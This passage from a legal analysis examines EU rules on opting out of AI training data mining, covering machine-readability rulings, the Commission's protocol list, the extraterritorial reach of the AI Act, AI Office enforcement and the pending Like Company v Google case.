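In *Kneschke v LAION*, the opt-out was in ordinary language. Robert Kneschke's photograph was on the website of a picture agency whose terms of use forbade automated programs from downloading or scraping its content. The Hamburg district court indicated in 2024 that such wording would be enough to opt out. But on 10 December 2025 the appeal court rejected Kneschke's appeal and held that the opt-out was invalid because it was not machine-readable, according to Westphal and Preiss (2025), in *German photographer loses appeal; court rules Laion's scraping met copyright rules*.

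According to Garrigues, a Spanish law firm, the test requires that software can find the reservation, interpret it and apply it reliably, because data mining is itself automated. The appeal court considered the technology of 2021, when LAION downloaded the picture. The same wording might therefore pass the test for a copy made today, because language models can now read terms of use. The validity of an opt-out would then depend on the date of each copy, which neither side can easily establish years later. Open Future's *LAION Round 2* (2025) calls the judgment the first substantive treatment of machine-readability by a court in an AI context, but its subtitle describes the result as a "lack of progress".

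A Danish court had reached the opposite conclusion two months earlier in *BoligPortal v ReData*. The claimant had prohibited data mining in a policy on an ordinary web page, linked from the bottom of its site. Trapova and Quintais report that the Danish Maritime and Commercial Court accepted this as an appropriate reservation under Article 4(3), and point out that the claimant did not need to use robots.txt. They think the case does not directly concern text and data mining but could have implications for that debate.

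The newspaper's notice would therefore probably be valid in Denmark, while in Hamburg the outcome might depend on when the crawler visited. The newspaper should keep the notice and add rules to its robots.txt file.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard Kneschke's further appeal on 3 September 2026, as Deutschlandfunk's *Fotograf klagt am Bundesgerichtshof gegen KI-Training* (2026) reported that morning. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December as the date of the decision. A ruling on the opt-out would settle the matter for German courts but not for Danish or Dutch ones. The Court of Justice of the EU could settle it for all of them, but is unlikely to do so in *Like Company v Google*, since Szpunar has advised it to declare the questions about training inadmissible.

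### The Commission's list of accepted protocols

The Commission hoped to avoid some of this uncertainty with a list of opt-out protocols that AI companies and rightholders both accept. It opened a consultation in December 2025. Trapova and Quintais covered the consultation and an online information session on implementing Measure 1.3. According to Open Future (2026), the Commission planned to combine the replies with a 2025 study for the EU Intellectual Property Office that identified the technical measures already in use. SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights* adds that the Commission would review the list at least every two years.

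The first workshop, in June 2026, ended in disagreement, and the Commission postponed the second. De Champris thinks none of the seven solutions under discussion is fit for purpose and objects most strongly to two. One is TDMRep, a protocol that lets a website state in code whether it reserves its data mining rights. French publishers developed it through a community group of the World Wide Web Consortium, which has not adopted it as a standard. The other, from the Creator Assertions Working Group, puts the opt-out in a file's metadata. De Champris would leave the work to bodies such as the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains robots.txt.

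He represents companies that would have to implement whatever goes on the list, and they benefit from waiting for a formal standard because they have fewer signals to obey until then. His complaint about procedure deserves more attention. He writes that the Commission excluded the technology companies' trade associations from the workshops, so AI developers had few representatives there. According to SCL, signatories had a standing invitation, but a small developer that has not signed may depend on an association to represent it. A protocol cannot easily count as "generally agreed" if many of the companies that must follow it had no part in the talks.

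In July the European Commission told the Parliament that it was still working towards an agreement. In October Creative Commons was still asking for a standard and an EU registry of opt-outs. The Commission had already invited bids in January 2025 for a feasibility study on a registry, as Trapova and Quintais reported that April. The study was to explore opt-outs for individual works, with identifiers for each work and metadata about its rights and licences.

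A registry of this kind would let the photographer opt out without the newspaper's help, and the entry could apply to every copy of the flood picture, including the one on the forum. The crawler's software would have to recognise the picture first, even if someone had cropped it or changed its colours. The registry would also need a way to check that the person who registers a work owns it.

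## Training outside the EU and the fit with copyright law

A valid opt-out has legal force only where EU copyright law applies, and many large developers train their models in the United States. Copyright is territorial, so a country's copyright law governs only acts done in that country. Under the EU's Rome II Regulation, a court hearing an infringement claim applies the law of the country for which the claimant seeks protection. A photographer who wants to rely on French copyright law therefore has to identify an infringing act in France.

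Recital 106 of the AI Act is hard to reconcile with this principle. Under it, any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market should comply with the copyright policy duty "regardless of the jurisdiction in which the copyright-relevant acts underpinning the training" take place. The stated aim is to prevent providers from gaining a competitive advantage in the EU by applying lower copyright standards than the EU's own.

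### A model trained in Virginia

Suppose the newspaper with the flood picture has blocked all AI crawlers in its robots.txt file, so nobody disputes the opt-out. A company ignores the file, trains an image model on the picture in a data centre in Virginia, and sells access to the model in the EU.

Quintais (2024), in *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality*, argues that this doesn't infringe EU copyright law if all the mining took place abroad. American law governs copies made in Virginia. The company does no further mining when it sells the model in France or Germany, so the conditions of the European exception don't apply. The photographer could still sue in the United States, where the company would probably plead fair use.

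The answer changes if part of the mining took place in the EU. Quintais considers web scraping the clearest example of such a link. Alexander Peukert, who later co-led the copyright work on the code of practice, proposed a similar test for the AI Act, under which the policy duty would apply if the provider scraped websites hosted on servers in the EU. This test works in simple cases, but it makes the photographer's protection depend on where the newspaper rents its server space. Many websites also use content delivery networks, which keep copies of pages on machines around the world to make them load faster, so a crawler in Virginia may receive the newspaper's page from an American machine.

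The company may have taken the picture from Common Crawl's archive instead of scraping it itself. Common Crawl has no duties under Article 53 because it doesn't provide a GPAI model. Quintais finds it difficult to see how a provider could make opt-outs effective for material that others have collected.

Eleonora Rosati, who gave evidence to the Lords alongside Trapova, would apply EU law more widely. As Quintais summarises her argument, copying that is "functionally" essential to training is part of a broader process connected to the EU if the company offers the model there. The photographer would then have a claim in an EU country even though every copy was made in Virginia. Quintais replies that EU copyright law treats copying for data mining and making a model available as different acts, and that the AI Act also separates training a model from placing it on the market.

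Quintais's argument is stronger under present law. Copyright gives its owner control over particular acts, such as copying a work or communicating it to the public, and a customer in Lyon who uses an image model does not repeat the copying done in Virginia. But if the model has memorised the flood picture and the company runs it on a server in Munich, there may be a copy in Germany under the Munich court's reasoning in the song lyrics case, regardless of where the model was trained.

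### A condition for entering the market

A company that trains its model outside the EU may have breached the AI Act even if it has not infringed copyright in the EU. Article 2(1)(a) applies the Act to everyone who places a GPAI model on the EU market, wherever they are established. Abbamonte, whom Quintais cites, calls the copyright policy a "market entry requirement". EU product safety law works the same way. A toy manufacturer in Vietnam must meet the EU's limits on lead to sell in the EU, although Vietnamese law governs its factory.

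The comparison has a weakness, because an inspector can find lead in the toy, whereas ignoring an opt-out leaves no comparable defect in the model. Two models could perform identically even if only one developer obeyed the newspaper's opt-out file. The EU does regulate how some imported goods are produced, but such a rule needs a clear basis in binding law.

Quintais doubts that the AI Act can require providers to follow EU copyright law when they train models outside the EU. Recitals explain a law's provisions, and the Court of Justice has repeatedly held that they cannot create rights or duties. Article 53(1)(c) requires a policy to comply with EU copyright law but does not mention copying abroad. In his view, Recital 106 widens that duty instead of explaining it. He also thinks it would be odd to fine a provider for failing to comply with EU copyright law when it has followed every copyright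 rule that applied to it.

Supporters of the market-access reading can answer that it rests on Articles 2 and 53, which are binding, so they don't need the recital to create a duty. Article 53 requires providers to identify and comply with reservations of rights, and the company can read and obey the newspaper's robots.txt file in Virginia just as it can in Dublin. But Article 53 also describes the policy as one to comply with "Union law", and a company can reasonably say that it has complied with a law that did not apply to its copying.

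The text supports either reading, so Quintais's objection is stronger against a copyright claim than against a fine under the AI Act. If the Commission fines a provider for ignoring opt-outs abroad, the provider can challenge the fine before the EU courts, which would then have to choose between the two readings.

Quintais preferred to avoid the conflict through the code of practice, in which providers would promise to offer in the EU only models that had complied with EU copyright law throughout their development. He called this "voluntary extraterritoriality". He was writing about the first draft. The experts later dropped its checks on third-party datasets, and Meta never signed, so the final code resolves less of the conflict than he had hoped. Companies can also make such promises outside the code. Cornelißen (2026) writes in *EuGH-Gutachten* that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft intend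 to respect a common robots.txt signal against AI training.

Quintais thanks Trapova, among others, for comments on drafts of his argument, but this does not show that she agrees with it. The closest she comes to addressing the issue is her call before the Lords committee for more cooperation between countries, which does not commit her to either reading of Recital 106.

### The AI Office and the national courts

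The dispute is difficult partly because the AI Act and copyright law have different purposes. *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality* (Quintais, 2025), a policy brief for the Lisbon Council, a think tank, describes the Act as public law modelled on product safety, and copyright as private law that rightholders enforce themselves. Meta and Google supported the research project, and Quintais's conclusion suits them. He had published the same argument on the Kluwer Copyright Blog seven months earlier.

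| | Copyright policy duty | Copyright |
|---|---|---|
| Who enforces it | The AI Office, for the Commission | The rightholder |
| Where | In Brussels, with review by the EU courts | In a national court |
| What must be shown | The provider has no adequate policy or does not follow it | Someone copied a protected work in that country without permission or an exception |
| Possible result | Orders and fines | Injunctions and damages |
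| Does it cover copying in Virginia? | Disputed | No, according to Quintais |

Quintais explains that, under Recitals 108 and 109, the Act does not interfere with the enforcement of copyright, and a provider that complies with the Act must still comply with copyright law. Article 2, which sets out the Act's scope, expressly preserves the EU's liability rules for online intermediaries but does not mention copyright. Quintais thinks this omission adds to developers' uncertainty.

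The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect. Its Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025, which mainly sought to postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems, did not delay that date. Under Articles 91 to 93 of the Act, the Commission can demand documents from a provider, evaluate a model itself if the documents are not enough, and request corrective measures. As a last resort, it can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled.

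The 3% limit on fines exceeds the fixed €15 million limit only for providers with turnover above €500 million. For a provider with turnover of €50 billion, the limit is €1.5 billion. The Commission can also fine a provider for giving it misleading information or refusing it access to a model.

None of this money would go to the photographer. The photographer also has no formal right to make the AI Office act, because Article 89 gives the right to complain only to downstream providers, the companies that build products on another company's model. The photographer can write to the AI Office, or use the complaints procedure if the model's provider has signed the code.

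German law may let copyright holders act against providers without going through the AI Office. Under section 823(2) of the German Civil Code, a person can claim damages from someone who breaks a law intended to protect that person. A photographer could argue that Article 53 is such a law. Recital 107 supports this argument for the public summary, because it lists enabling copyright holders to enforce their rights as one of the summary's purposes. The argument is weaker for the duty to have a copyright policy, since Recital 106 is about competition. A provider would point out in both cases that the Act leaves the supervision of GPAI models to the Commission alone.

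The competition rationale fits Germany's Act against Unfair Competition better. The Act lets competitors and certain associations seek an injunction against a company that breaks a rule meant to regulate market conduct. A developer that trains only on licensed pictures could argue that its rival saved money by ignoring opt-outs when it trained in Virginia. Recital 106 is meant to prevent that advantage, and the developer would not have to prove any copying in Germany. It would still have to persuade the court that the duty extends to training abroad.

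### What *Like Company v Google* can settle

The first generative AI case before the Court of Justice touches on many of these questions but will probably not settle them. The Hungarian court sent its questions in April 2025, and the Court of Justice heard the parties on 10 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*. Advocate General Szpunar delivered his opinion on 3 November. The judges have been deliberating since then, and no date has been set for the judgment.

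Like Company runs Hungarian websites, including one about Lake Balaton that published an article in 2023 about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to the lake. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* that a user asked Google's chatbot to summarise the article. The answer included the dimensions of a special pool and critics' objections, neither of which was in the original. Like Company relies on a separate right that Article 15 of the CDSM Directive gives press publishers over the online use of their publications, and does not claim copyright in its articles.

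At the hearing, Szpunar asked Google about territoriality. According to TechnoLlama's *An end to the input output dichotomy in AI copyright*, Google answered that Hungarian law applied because Like Company sought protection in Hungary, but that this law could not extend to the place where the training happened. Google wanted the court to analyse each act individually. Szpunar discusses training outside the EU in the part of his opinion that he regards as hypothetical, and he warns that some of his views there are provisional.

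Advocate General Szpunar wants the Court of Justice of the European Union to leave the training questions unanswered, but he adds that the text and data mining (TDM) exception generally permits training, according to *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), the Court's press release on his opinion. Cornelißen describes two limits. Developers may not collect from obviously illegal sources or get around technical protection, and they must respect machine-readable opt-outs. Szpunar accepts robots.txt as such an opt-out, and thinks a website's terms of use may be enough if current crawlers can reliably interpret them.

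Szpunar argues that rightholders can use the public summary under the AI Act to check whether a developer respected their opt-out. This is optimistic, given how little the regional newspaper could learn from OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.5.

Szpunar's advice on chatbot answers could help publishers more, and it avoids most of the territorial problem. A chatbot that retrieves an article to answer a user in Hungary is using it online there, wherever the developer trained the model. In his view, this use can infringe the publisher's right if the chatbot got around a paywall or similar barrier, or if its answer recognisably reuses the article's wording so extensively that the reader no longer needs the original. Anyone may still repeat the facts. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, he would also hold the chatbot's provider responsible if such uses are inherent in its business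 model or if it has not taken credible and effective measures against them.

Rijo reports that Szpunar also rejected Google's argument that publishers implicitly license their freely accessible articles for this use. But Szpunar thought the dolphin answer probably did not infringe, which is unsurprising because so much of the summary was invented.

If the judges follow him, the regional newspaper could have a claim over a chatbot's close retelling of its flood report. The photographer would gain less, because the right belongs to the publisher and the case is about text. If the judges instead answer the training questions, their interpretation would bind courts in all 27 member states. In *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues (2026) urge the Court to be cautious. Trapova is not one of the comment's four listed authors.

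### New copyright rules and the internal market

In its 2026 report on copyright and AI, the European Parliament asks for the itemised lists of protected works and also for EU copyright law to apply to every generative AI model on the EU market, wherever the developer trained it. If this rule became law, the photographer could sue over the copies made in Virginia, and the dispute about Recital 106 would lose most of its importance. The report is not binding, and the Parliament cannot propose legislation itself, but the Commission can, and it is already reviewing the CDSM Directive.

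Trapova has discussed the EU's power to legislate on copyright in a different context, in a 2023 article on whether the EU could extend copyright to works that AI systems produce without a human author. In her summary for the Kluwer Copyright Blog, she starts from the principle that the EU has only the powers its member states have given it. They have given it no specific power over copyright, and in cultural matters it can only coordinate. The EU's thirteen copyright directives and three regulations therefore all rest on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the EU to harmonise national laws for the sake of the internal market.

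Supporters of an extension argue that free AI-generated works will compete with human works that users have to license, and that without protection there will be too little investment in AI-generated works. Trapova called the assumption behind this "borderline speculation", because nobody had carried out an EU-wide impact assessment. Unlike the UK, the EU had not consulted the public on the question. She wanted lawmakers to hear from everyone affected, "not only those with the loudest lobby voice in Brussels".

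Trapova expects subsidiarity to pose little difficulty because it never has for copyright legislation. Under this principle, the EU should act only where member states cannot achieve the aim well enough themselves. Proportionality is the more serious obstacle, and she applies it in three steps.

1. The measure must be suitable. Copyright protection would have to remove an actual or imminent obstacle to trade, and there was not enough evidence of one.
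2. It must be necessary, meaning that no milder measure would work as well. Copyright lasts a very long time and gives broad rights, while an AI system can produce large numbers of works in seconds. Automatic protection would therefore take a great deal of material out of the public domain.
3. Its benefits must outweigh its burdens, including those on people who neither develop AI systems nor distribute their output.

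Trapova concludes that proportionality must prevent overprotection if the EU ever extends copyright in this way. She is not confident that it would do so, because critics have described both principles as window dressing and the courts rarely strike down a legislative choice.

Applying her test to providers' duties is an inference, because her article is not about Article 53. Her demand for evidence has some force here, since the copyright duties entered the AI Act late in the negotiations, long after the Commission published its impact assessment for the original proposal. Her second step is much less of an obstacle, because a duty to obey opt-outs or describe training data creates no new exclusive rights and takes nothing out of the public domain. The Parliament's proposal on training abroad would need a stronger justification, since it would expose developers to European copyright claims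 for acts that may be lawful where they occur. Its supporters could point to the competitive disadvantage for companies that train in the EU, which is at least an internal-market argument, but on Trapova's approach they would have to show how large that disadvantage is.

In two related questions on Trapova's June 2023 podcast, the interviewer from information labs suggested that EU legislators' approach to copyright benefits only a limited number of cultural industries, and asked where she saw a risk of using "an elephant gun to kill a fly". The phrase comes from her own post, where she uses it to explain proportionality. She had in mind legislation that gives AI-generated works decades of protection before anyone has established that the market needs it.
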